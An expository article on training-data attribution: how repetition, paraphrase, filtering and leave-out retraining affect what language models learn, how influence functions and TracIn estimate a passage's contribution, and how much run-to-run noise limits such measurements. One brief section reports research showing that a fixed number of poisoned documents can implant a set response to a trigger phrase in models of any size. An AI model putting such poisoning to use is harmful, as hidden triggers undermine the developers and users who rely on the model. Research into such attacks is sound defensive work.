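Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not ask the models questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies is stronger evidence that varied wording helps. Their models could recite a biography but answered questions about it only if they had trained on several versions of it. The dot-product rule may explain this result.

Suppose a model predicts Anya's birth month from an activation that has a part of length 0.6 for her name and a part of length 0.8 for the wording. Suppose also that the parts for different wordings are perpendicular. The activations for two contexts with the same wording have a dot product of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the wordings differ, the activations share only the name part, so their dot product is 0.36.

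If the model trains on a single wording until its score for October has risen by 10 points, the score rises by only 3.6 in a question worded differently. Training on more copies of the sentence adds little, because the error on it has almost disappeared. With five wordings, training on each one also raises the score in the other four, so each needs to add only 10 / (1 + 4 × 0.36), or 4.1 points, to its own score for all five to rise by 10. The question then gains 5 × 0.36 × 4.1, or 7.4 points. With ten wordings, it gains 8.5.

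In this toy model, varied wording makes the fact usable because the name is the only thing all the versions share, so training links the answer to the name. This advantage appears only once the errors have shrunk. Over the first few exposures, a copy and a paraphrase improve the model's answer to the question equally, which may partly explain why Chang and colleagues found no clear advantage for paraphrases after ten exposures.

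Some developers now rewrite a small collection of texts many times instead of repeating it. According to a post on timkellogg.me, the small models Baguettotron and Monad trained only on Wikipedia's most important articles, which language models had rephrased many times. The post shows that the approach is feasible, but it doesn't show how much the rewriting added because it doesn't compare these models with ones trained on the original articles.

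Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of a related method in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, had it generate new text without any prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The second model reached a loss of about 3.43 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. The generated text contained no information from outside the 200 million tokens, so the improvement must come from how the second model encountered that information. Kim and colleagues suggest that the procedure works like averaging the predictions of two models.

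### A small share repeated many times

Repetition can also do harm. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues trained models on text that included a small share of repeated data, and found that loss on new text was highest when that data was repeated a moderate number of times. They compared the damage to losing some of the model's weights, and linked it to the decay of induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a pattern from earlier in the context window.

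Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training budgets closer to current practice. In each run, 90 percent of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10 percent from a smaller pool that appeared R times. The total stayed the same, so a higher R meant a smaller pool.

At the worst value of R, the loss on held-out text was between 1.0 and 4.2 percent higher than without repetition. The worst case was a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times for a model with 34 million weights, and a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times for one with 344 million.

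The peak is probably in the middle because a few repeats of a large pool are nearly as good as new text, while a model soon memorizes a tiny pool, which then produces almost no gradient. A mid-sized pool is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a linear regression with duplicated data, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

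Repeated text can waste more computation than is spent training on it. At the worst R, a model with 344 million weights did only as well as one trained using 67 percent as much computation and no repeated text. Leaving out the repeated tokens would have saved 10 percent of the computation and probably given a better model. The 67 percent figure comes from a curve fitted to only six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues consider the peak itself more reliable.

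### Repeating the whole collection

Developers who run short of text repeat all of it. In the best-known study of how many passes are worthwhile, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes are worth nearly as much as the same amount of new text.

Their formula builds on a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to many training runs to predict the loss of others. The usual form, known as the Chinchilla law, is

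L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that the contribution of repeated tokens decays exponentially. If the collection has U distinct tokens and the model makes r further passes after the first, adding up an exponentially shrinking contribution gives an effective amount of text

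D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

where R* determines how fast the value decays. They adjusted the number of weights in a similar way. With R* set to 15, for illustration, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of new text and 16 passes are worth 10.5, while no number of passes can be worth more than 16.

Another pass can make the model worse, which this formula does not allow for. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights for up to 16 passes. About a quarter of the runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than that single pass.

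Chai and Xiong measured how much repeated tokens are worth compared with new ones. If four passes over a billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 3.1 billion, the three billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2.1 billion new ones, so each is worth 0.7 of a new token. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. In later passes, the value depended on how many tokens the model trained on per weight. Over eight passes, the value of a repeated token averaged zero or less when the model trained on 5 tokens per weight, and about 0.65 of a new token when it trained on 300.

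They also measured how much higher the loss is than after training on an equal number of new tokens. In bits per byte, where a bit is 0.69 nats and a byte is roughly one character, the difference was close to

0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N / U

where R is now the total number of passes. Four passes over a billion tokens cost a model with 100 million weights about 0.006 bits per byte, and one with 300 million about 0.018. A larger model therefore has less use for repetition if the amount of text stays the same. In separate runs on a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion.

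The order of the repeats mattered even more. When models went through one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when the repeats were spread out, although every token appeared equally often. This fits the pattern that Chang and colleagues found, since what a model learns from a portion that never returns can fade over the rest of training. Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, a weak form of rewording, helped only when there were many passes.

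### How settings change the limit

The number of useful passes also depends on the training settings. Kim and colleagues first trained a model with 300 million weights on their 200 million tokens using standard settings, and its loss on new text eventually rose with further passes. They then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay together. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value of 0.1, and the best number of passes was 8 or 16, depending on the model's size. With tuned settings, larger models always did better. The largest, with 1.4 billion weights, did as well as the standard settings would have done with about twice as much text.

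Because weight decay shrinks all weights, it probably removes details that only one passage supports and leaves patterns that many passages reinforce. If so, the settings that let a model benefit from more passes also reduce what it retains of any single sentence. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that the best weight decay grows with the number of passes to the power of 0.66, so doubling the passes raises it by about 58 percent. Earlier scaling laws, and Chai and Xiong's, came from runs that kept weight decay fixed. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe's loss fell to 3.35 nats, then rose with more computation. By tuning the settings and averaging the predictions of several models, Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 nats with the same computation and less than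 3.20 with ten times as much.

Researchers still disagree about the right formula. The one in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, as Baron and colleagues write it out, adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (UR)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

The penalty is zero for one pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) instead uses a formula in which overfitting depends on the size of the model and the amount of distinct text, with no separate effect of passes. Bryant reports that this formula gave the best predictions on five published sets of language-model runs. Baron and colleagues generally found that the formula with the penalty for passes fits better.

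Nearly all of this work measures loss on new text. This is closer to measuring a capability than loss on the repeated text is, but it is still an average over everything. Kim and colleagues also tested mathematics, by training Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three tests was 30.6 percent after standard training and 34.5 percent with smaller batches. Adding repeated passes raised it to 35.8 percent, although accuracy on school word problems fell from 44.5 to 44.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the smaller batches, and the benefit of repeated passes varied between tests that seem to measure the same ability.

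### Repeated good text or new poor text

A developer can often avoid repeating text by accepting worse text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) compared these options using a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, which kept 2 to 50 percent of it, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text.

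With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst models. But with enough training, it gave better models than all five filtered versions when the models had at least 330 million weights. Repetition is probably part of the reason. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens would go through that selection nearly 800 times but the whole sample only 16 times.

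Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words of additional web pages and mixed these pages into the sample. A model with 330 million weights eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone, although small models did worse. Shuffling destroys a page's sentences but preserves which words occur together, so some of what a sentence contributes may come from the words it contains, regardless of what it states.

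Filtering still makes sense for now. With a billion-weight model, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens, but it took ten passes with a sample of 10 billion. For a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. They also expect text that states falsehoods in the style of reliable text to do lasting harm, but they found little of it when they searched Common Crawl for statements about four school and university subjects.

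### A fixed number of documents

In most of these experiments, a text's effect depends on its share of the collection. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an exception. They found that a roughly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training text, could teach models of different sizes a narrow response, such as a set reaction to a particular phrase.

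This is less surprising given that, for a given batch size, a document makes up the same share of the update it contributes to, however long training lasts. More training text leaves longer gaps in which the model can forget, but text that never contains the phrase may do little to undo the response. Chang and colleagues also found that larger models gain more from each exposure. Since larger models usually train on more text, this could offset the longer gaps. But the invented facts in that experiment faded even though no text contradicted them, so the absence of competing text can't be the whole explanation.

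The finding may not extend to broad capabilities. A model learns a narrow response from documents that all contain the same association, and nothing else in the collection resembles it, so the model starts with almost no tendency to give that response. An ability such as reading comprehension consists of many associations. Any one document covers only a few of them, and much of the collection already supports the ability.

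Under the Chinchilla law, a fixed set of ordinary documents lowers the loss less as the collection grows. Adding n tokens to a collection of D tokens lowers the loss by about β × B × n / D^(β+1). In Kim and colleagues' curves, β is about 0.23 or 0.24, so in a collection ten times as large, the same documents lower the average loss only about a seventeenth as much. To get the same improvement, a developer would need about 17 times as many documents, which is a larger share of the text than before.

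## What happens when text is left out of training

The most direct way to test a passage's contribution is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is called leave-out retraining. This method requires no assumption about how gradients add up, and it captures indirect effects, such as the passage making later text easier to learn from.

The drawback is that every passage needs its own training run. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 275 models with 67 million weights each on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. This took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, or 21 hours per model. Leaving out each sentence in turn would have taken about 51 million hours, nearly 6,000 years on one processor. Researchers therefore leave out many passages at once, either at random or by kind.

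### Leaving out text at random

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found a way to measure millions of documents with a few hundred models. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 of the 400 models had therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 had not. A document's counterfactual memorization is

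mem(x) = average accuracy on x of the models trained with x − average accuracy on x of the models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in the document that match the model's most probable next token. The same 400 models are used for every document, and averaging over them removes much of the noise. Zhang and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of training one pair of models per document, partly because chance differences between two runs would hide the effect.

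The highest-scoring documents were mostly unusual in form. A 1937 news report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it let the models predict an additional 65 percent of its tokens. A soup recipe scored 0.58. Reports of specific events typically scored lower, and articles made from a template scored close to zero, including one about new stock options that scored 0.04. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even models trained on them predicted them badly.

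Near-duplicates explain many of the low scores. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these, articles with more duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). If an article has four near-duplicates, a model trained on a random quarter of the collection without that article still has a 68 percent chance of training on at least one of them. With ten, the chance is 94 percent. An article can therefore have a low score even if the models learned what it states.

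Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on one document affected accuracy on another. For most news articles that they had kept out of training, no single training document made a noticeable difference. When one did, it was usually a copy of the article. The largest effect, 0.38, was between two copies of a Reuters story at different web addresses. Two versions of an Associated Press story on different sites had an effect of 0.12. Pairs with effects below 0.02 had no visible connection.

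These models trained on the same text 60 times, far more than usual, and their memorization grew with the number of passes. The scores therefore overstate a document's effect in an ordinary training run. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that larger models would show effects between documents that share a meaning but few words. Their own models, with 112 million weights, may have been too small to show these effects.

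### Leaving out a rare construction

A model's accuracy on a document measures how well it remembers that document. To study an ability instead, researchers can remove every sentence that shows it from the training data and test whether the model still learns it. Grammar suits this approach because a program can find most sentences with a given construction, though researchers have also removed whole categories of arithmetic text.

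"A beautiful five days" uses a rare English construction in which "a" comes before an adjective, a number and a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 sentences with this construction in a collection of 100 million words, or about one sentence in 5,000. They trained small models with and without these sentences, using three seeds for each version. They replaced the removed sentences with repeats of other sentences to keep the amount of text equal.

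The test had 2,027 sentences containing the construction, none of them from the training text. A model passed an item if it scored the correct phrase higher than four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full collection passed about 70 percent of the items, and models that had never trained on the construction passed 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20 percent of the time. That is a fairer baseline, and 47 percent is still well above it.

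Removing the sentences lowered accuracy by 23 points, but much of the ability survived. Misra and Mahowald next looked for the sentences that had supported it by removing other kinds of text along with the construction itself. These included phrases such as "a few days", which appear about 55,000 times in the collection, and sentences that treat a plural amount as singular, such as "Five miles is a long way to go". Without such sentences, the models assigned the unseen construction a probability 36.5 percent lower on average. Removing an even larger number of unrelated sentences had less effect. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which seem most closely related to the construction, made almost no difference.

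In ordinary text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which alone favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When Misra and Mahowald removed enough sentences to make the two equally common in that position, the models' scores for the construction dropped sharply, one of the largest effects. Part of what looks like knowledge of a rare construction may therefore be a general preference for a word order that appears in hundreds of thousands of sentences.

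Removing the related sentences mattered much less when the models had trained on direct examples of the construction. When the direct examples were missing, the related sentences could partly replace them.

### Leaving out fifteen kinds of grammatical evidence

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) adopts a distinction from research on how children learn language. Direct evidence for a rule is a sentence that displays it, and indirect evidence is a sentence from which a learner would have to infer it. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, tested whether indirect evidence is enough for fifteen points of English grammar. For each, they removed the sentences that a filter identified as direct evidence and trained new models on the rest. For example, they trained a model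 without sentences in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, then tested whether it gave "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" a higher probability than "A sketch of lights don't appear".

The models still did surprisingly well. This was true of both transformers (the design behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time). The transformers predicted ordinary text better, but the two designs did equally well on the grammar tests. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the same method, describes the effect of the filtering on judgements of grammar as "quite low".

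The experiment showed that other sentences can support these abilities but did not identify them. To find them, Dai and colleagues trained five models on the full Wikipedia text with different starting weights and used influence functions to rank every sentence by how much it seemed to support the model's preference for correct sentences. For each point of grammar, they set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent of the text. They then retrained each model without those sentences, and again without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

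In all fifteen cases and for all five models, accuracy on new test sentences fell further when the selected sentences were missing. The additional loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The loss was also specific to the rule, since removing the sentences selected for one rule typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points.

For five of the rules, there was enough direct evidence to remove 60,000 sentences of it as well. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent.

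| Example (wrong form marked *) | All text | Without random sentences | Without selected indirect evidence | Without a sample of direct evidence | Share of direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This goose isn't / *weren't bothering Edward | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 21% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / *suffers | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 87% |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / *don't appear | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 13% |
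| Most cashiers are disliked / *flirted | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 57% |
| No man has revealed more than / *at least 5 forks | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 71.3 | 34% |

The comparison between the two kinds of evidence is not quite fair, because Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. Plenty of direct evidence also remained in most cases. Even so, in the second row, removing nearly seven eighths of the sentences that display the rule did less damage than removing an equal number that don't.

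Some of the evidence counted as indirect was direct. For three of the rules, the filters caught a construction only when it used words from the test, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence for the agreement between "those" and its noun because "products" was not one of the test words. Other selected sentences really were indirect evidence. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supported the choice between "themselves" and "itself" in sentences with a more complicated subject.

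One of the largest losses was on a rule that the full models had barely learned. Accuracy fell from 55 to 6 percent, when guessing would score 50 percent. The retrained models consistently preferred the wrong sentence, so retraining had reversed a preference rather than removed a skill. On the five rules where the full models scored at least 90 percent, the additional loss was between 3 and 12 points.

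A model can therefore learn an ability without the sentences that show it most directly, because it can learn from other sentences instead. It is unclear how far this extends beyond the tested rules. Dai and colleagues cite *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* as finding only weak generalization of this kind, and they cite other studies in which it failed for particular constructions.

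### Dividing the credit between two sentences

As with the five passages about Anya's birthday, leaving out one passage at a time gives a misleading total when passages can replace each other. The smallest case, with only two sentences, shows how one might divide the credit:

A: "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

B: "Anya Briar Forger celebrates her birthday on October 2."

Suppose either sentence alone is enough for the model to answer "In which month was Anya born?" If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, removing one sentence leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0.

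The Shapley value is a way of dividing the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. Applied to training text, the procedure is to add the passages one at a time, record how much the score rises when each one joins, and average over every possible order:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(the passages before i, and i) − v(the passages before i)]

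Here v is the score of a model trained on the passages in brackets. Sentences A and B can be added in two orders. In either order, the first sentence raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each sentence's average contribution is therefore one half.

Under this division, the credits add up to the total, passages with the same effect in every combination get the same credit, and a passage that never changes the score gets none. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that has these properties and also makes a passage's credit for the sum of two measures equal the sum of its credits for each. But these are requirements for a fair division, and nothing in the training of a model makes them true or false. Other reasonable procedures divide the credit between the same two sentences differently.

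| Procedure | Credit for A | Credit for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence from the full text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the sentence to text that has neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Compare models trained on random quarters of the text | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row uses the method of Zhang and colleagues, applied to answers instead of tokens. Sentence A makes a difference only in the three quarters of models that lack B. If the models had trained on random halves of the data instead, each sentence would have received 0.5.

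Shapley values alone are also not enough to predict what happens if a publisher withdraws one text. In the original case, removing either sentence would change nothing. If the model needed both sentences to answer the question, each would again get one half, but removing either would destroy the ability.

The result also depends on how we divide the text. Suppose we treat B as two clauses, both of which the model needs if it doesn't have A. The three pieces can be added in six orders. A supplies the answer in four of them, and each clause of B completes it in one. A's credit rises to two thirds and the two clauses share the remaining third, although the text hasn't changed. In a dispute over payment, an author could gain or lose credit because someone divided the text into chapters instead of books.

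Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for real collections, because they require training a model on every combination of passages. Twenty passages have 1,048,576 combinations. Some attribution methods try to estimate the values during a single training run.

### Noise between runs

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, studied chance differences between training runs, using image classifiers small enough to retrain many times. They used 150 images of three handwritten digits in one experiment and 500 small photographs in another. They trained ten models on the full set and, for each image, ten more with that image left out. They kept the last five checkpoints of every run and measured how removing a training image changed the loss on each test image.

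They then computed a p-value for each effect, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if removing the image had no effect on average. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. When the runs had different starting weights, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, so noise usually hid the effect of a single image. When the runs started from the same weights and only the order of the images varied, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but only to 0.49 for the photographs. The starting weights were thus the larger source of noise. Results were noisier for a more complex network, whose average p-value for the digits was 0.79 even with fixed starting weights.

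These p-values probably understate the problem, because the test treats all 2,500 pairings of the 50 checkpoints on each side as independent, although they come from only ten runs per side. However, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of images with a consistent effect in most of their experiments, and they recommend relying on attribution only for such pairs.

One image was nearly 1 percent of the digit training set, while a sentence may be one part in billions of a language model's text. The effect of a single sentence should therefore be harder to detect, except on questions that depend on that sentence alone. Larger language models' test scores also vary between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights three times, with different starting weights and data orders. The model's scores on BLiMP,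 the collection of sentence pairs that Dai and colleagues also used, spanned 1.6 percentage points.

### How many runs a small effect needs

The number of runs required follows from a standard formula. Suppose that scores on a test have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, and that a text raises the score by 0.06 points. The first number is an assumption, and the second is similar in size to a figure that came up in copyright litigation. An experimenter wants to compare runs with the text and runs without it, using a test at the 5 percent level that would detect the effect 80 percent of the time. The number of runs in each group, or arm, is

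n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.06)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Measuring one text takes about 2,180 runs across the two arms. At 21 hours per run, as for Dai and colleagues' small models, that is about 45,000 processor hours.

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. The 1.6-point span in the three runs with 3 billion weights suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points, which would more than triple that number. On a test of 1,000 questions, one question is worth 0.1 points, which is more than the effect, so in most pairs of runs the text's own effect would not be visible.

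Removing texts in groups makes their effect much easier to detect. If ten texts each contribute 0.06 points and their effects add up, removing all ten changes the score by 0.6 points, and about a dozen runs per arm are enough. This is why the grammar experiments could find clear effects with three or five runs. But the result applies to the group. Dividing the change by ten gives the average contribution, not that of any one text, and redundancy can make even the average misleading.

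### Twin runs

Twin runs reduce the noise, because a lucky start raises the scores of both models and cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of ρ between the twins' scores, the number of pairs needed is

n = 1,090 × (1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.9 would therefore reduce the number of runs needed from 2,180 to 218, or 109 pairs. If the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs.

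The correlation can be low. Dai and colleagues gave each retrained model the same starting weights and data order as its reference model, apart from the missing sentences. They compared models trained without indirect evidence with models trained without random sentences. Going by their published standard deviations, the paired differences varied less than expected from unrelated runs for only about half of the fifteen rules. These figures are rough because there were only five models per rule, but they give no sign that the pairing greatly reduced the noise. The experiment with 3 billion weights gave a similar result. It compared models with and without a first stage of training on artificial text, and the effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points even though each comparison used the same seed.

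Part of the reason is that small differences between runs grow during training, as Speck and Shepard found with their twins. Removing sentences may make this worse by shifting all later sentences into different batches. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this shift by leaving the image in place and setting its weight in the loss to zero. Both runs can also start from a late checkpoint, which gives them less time to diverge. But the comparison then measures only what the passage adds to a model that has already done most of its learning.

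A twin run also tests only one set of conditions. Dai and colleagues' five reference models were all trained on the data in the same order, so the models' agreement doesn't establish that the results would hold under another order. An experimenter who wants a general answer still has to repeat the pairs with different seeds.

### Smoother measures

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to score answers on a continuous scale instead of as right or wrong. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their seeds, and reports both kinds of score for every test. It recommends concluding that one training set is better than another only if the improvement exceeds the variation between seeds.

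Loss can vary very little between runs. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), five runs of a model with 5.5 million weights, which differed only in their starting weights, had an average perplexity of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046. This corresponds to an average loss of 2.63 nats with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Even so, detecting that a text lowered this loss by 0.001 nats would take about 170 runs with the text and 170 without it.

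But a measure with little noise is useful only if the text's effect on it is not even smaller than the noise. The earlier estimate of one arXiv paper's contribution to predicting other papers was 0.000006 nats. With the same noise, detecting that effect would take nearly 5 million runs per arm. This number is rough, because the noise and the estimated effect come from very different models, but no plausible reduction in noise would close such a large gap.

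The measure must also be closely tied to the ability in question, and average loss is not. As a compromise, Dai and colleagues based the loss for their significance test on the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and the incorrect sentence. This loss changes smoothly and still depends on the grammatical rule. However, it can improve without any more correct answers if the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right.

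Averaging over checkpoints takes less compute than either approach. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that measuring the variation between seeds takes too much compute for large models, and proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. Averaging those checkpoints' scores smooths out fluctuations from one update to the next. But it can't remove the effect of the starting weights, because all checkpoints of a run share them. The starting weights were the larger source of noise in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

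## How a passage's contribution is estimated without retraining

Measuring a passage's contribution by retraining can take thousands of runs, so researchers usually estimate it from gradients, using a single run or only the finished model. This estimate is called an attribution score. Most attribution scores extend the dot-product rule, which gives the effect of one update, to a whole training run. They differ in what they assume about the rest of the run and in the kind of contribution they estimate.

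### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the finished weights would shift if a passage counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the loss on a question. The formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* is

influence of s on q = −g_q · H⁻¹ g_s

If the training text has n passages, removing passage s changes the loss on question q by about (1/n) g_q · H⁻¹ g_s. Here g_s and g_q are the gradients of the loss on the passage and on the question, both taken at the weights the model has when training ends. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H, a table with an entry for every pair of weights. Each entry of H gives the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as the other weight moves, averaged over the training text.

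The inverse curvature accounts for how strongly the other text opposes a change in each weight. Suppose a fully trained model has two weights. Moving the first by x raises the average training loss by ½ × 100 × x², and moving the second by x raises it by ½ × 1 × x², so their curvatures are 100 and 1. If a passage's loss, multiplied by a small number ε, is now added to the average, a weight with curvature h settles where ½hx² + εgx is lowest, where g is the gradient of the passage's loss for that weight. This happens at x = −εg/h. For the same g, a weight with higher curvature moves less, so the first weight moves 1/100 as far as the second.

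If the question's gradient is (1, 1), two passages compare as follows.

| Passage | Gradient | Plain dot product | After dividing by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.02 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

By the plain dot product, passage A helps twice as much as passage B. After accounting for curvature, B helps 50 times as much as A, because A mainly affects a weight that can't move far without sharply raising the loss on other text. Adam also divides gradients weight by weight, but it does so to set the step size, whereas the inverse curvature describes where the weights settle after further training on the other text.

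The entries for pairs of weights matter too. In a test with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out H⁻¹ made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹ included, many of the 7s were harmful. They were so unlike the test image, by the model's measure, that training on them lowered the probability it gave to the image being a 7.

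Computing and inverting H for a model with p weights takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries and p³ is 10²⁷. The usual alternative is to compute H⁻¹g_q once per question, using an iterative procedure that doesn't require storing H, and then take its dot product with each passage's gradient. Each iteration takes about as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of iterations.

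The theory assumes that the loss is smooth, that it has a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. The last two assumptions do not hold for large language models, so the score needs a different interpretation for them.

### Influence functions for large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed such scores for language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Earlier work had stopped at about 300 million. Their formula is

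influence of s on f = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ g_s

where f is the log-probability of a chosen answer to a prompt and ∇f is its gradient. A positive score therefore means that the passage makes the answer more likely. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature that treats the model's outputs as changing in a straight line with the weights, so its curvatures are never negative. I is the identity matrix, and the damping term λ adds the same amount to every curvature.

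With these changes, the score estimates how the finished weights would move if the passage counted slightly more in the training loss while a penalty kept the model's other predictions and its weights close to their current values. It no longer estimates the result of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this penalized change in the weights, and they leave open how well it reflects real training.

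Damping affects the ranking. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. In the example with two weights, λ would be 5.05. The scores of A and B would then be 0.019 and 0.165, so B would lead by a factor of about 9 instead of 50. A very large λ would restore the ranking by plain dot product.

An approximation called EK-FAC makes G manageable. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature table has 16 trillion entries. Because the layer's gradient is a sum of outer products of activations and error signals, EK-FAC can instead store two smaller tables, one of how the 1,000 activations vary together and one of how the 4,000 error signals vary together. It finds the main directions of variation in each table and measures one curvature for each of the 4 million pairs of directions. The two tables and the curvatures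 total 21 million numbers, about five times the number of weights in the layer. The method assumes that weights in different layers do not interact. When choosing the directions, it also assumes that activations and error signals vary independently.

Fitting these tables takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model, and using them for each new question takes little. Most of the remaining computation goes into the gradients of the candidate passages. Computing these for the whole training text takes as much computation as training the model, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every question.

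Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This is fast, but it misses passages that express a related idea in other words. The other was to compress the questions' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once, which meant each passage's gradient had to be computed only once for all of them. With this method they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which was still a fraction of the training text.

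They also left out the attention weights and scored only the feed-forward blocks. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives some idea of what this omits. In its test on a tiny language model, the attention weights made up 25 percent of the weights analysed and accounted for 14.5 percent of the influence.

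### TracIn

Influence functions start from the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which instead adds up changes in loss during training. In the ideal version, each update uses one passage, and a passage's score is the total drop in the loss on the question over the updates that used it. The scores of all passages then add up exactly to the total drop in that loss over training.

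Real updates use batches, so Garima and colleagues divide the drop among a batch's texts with the dot-product rule:

TracIn(s, q) = (1/b) × the sum of η_t g_q(θ_t) · g_s(θ_t) over the updates t that used s

Here b is the number of texts in a batch, η_t is the learning rate, and θ_t is the list of weights just before update t. On a small network that classified digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss for each update had a correlation of 0.978.

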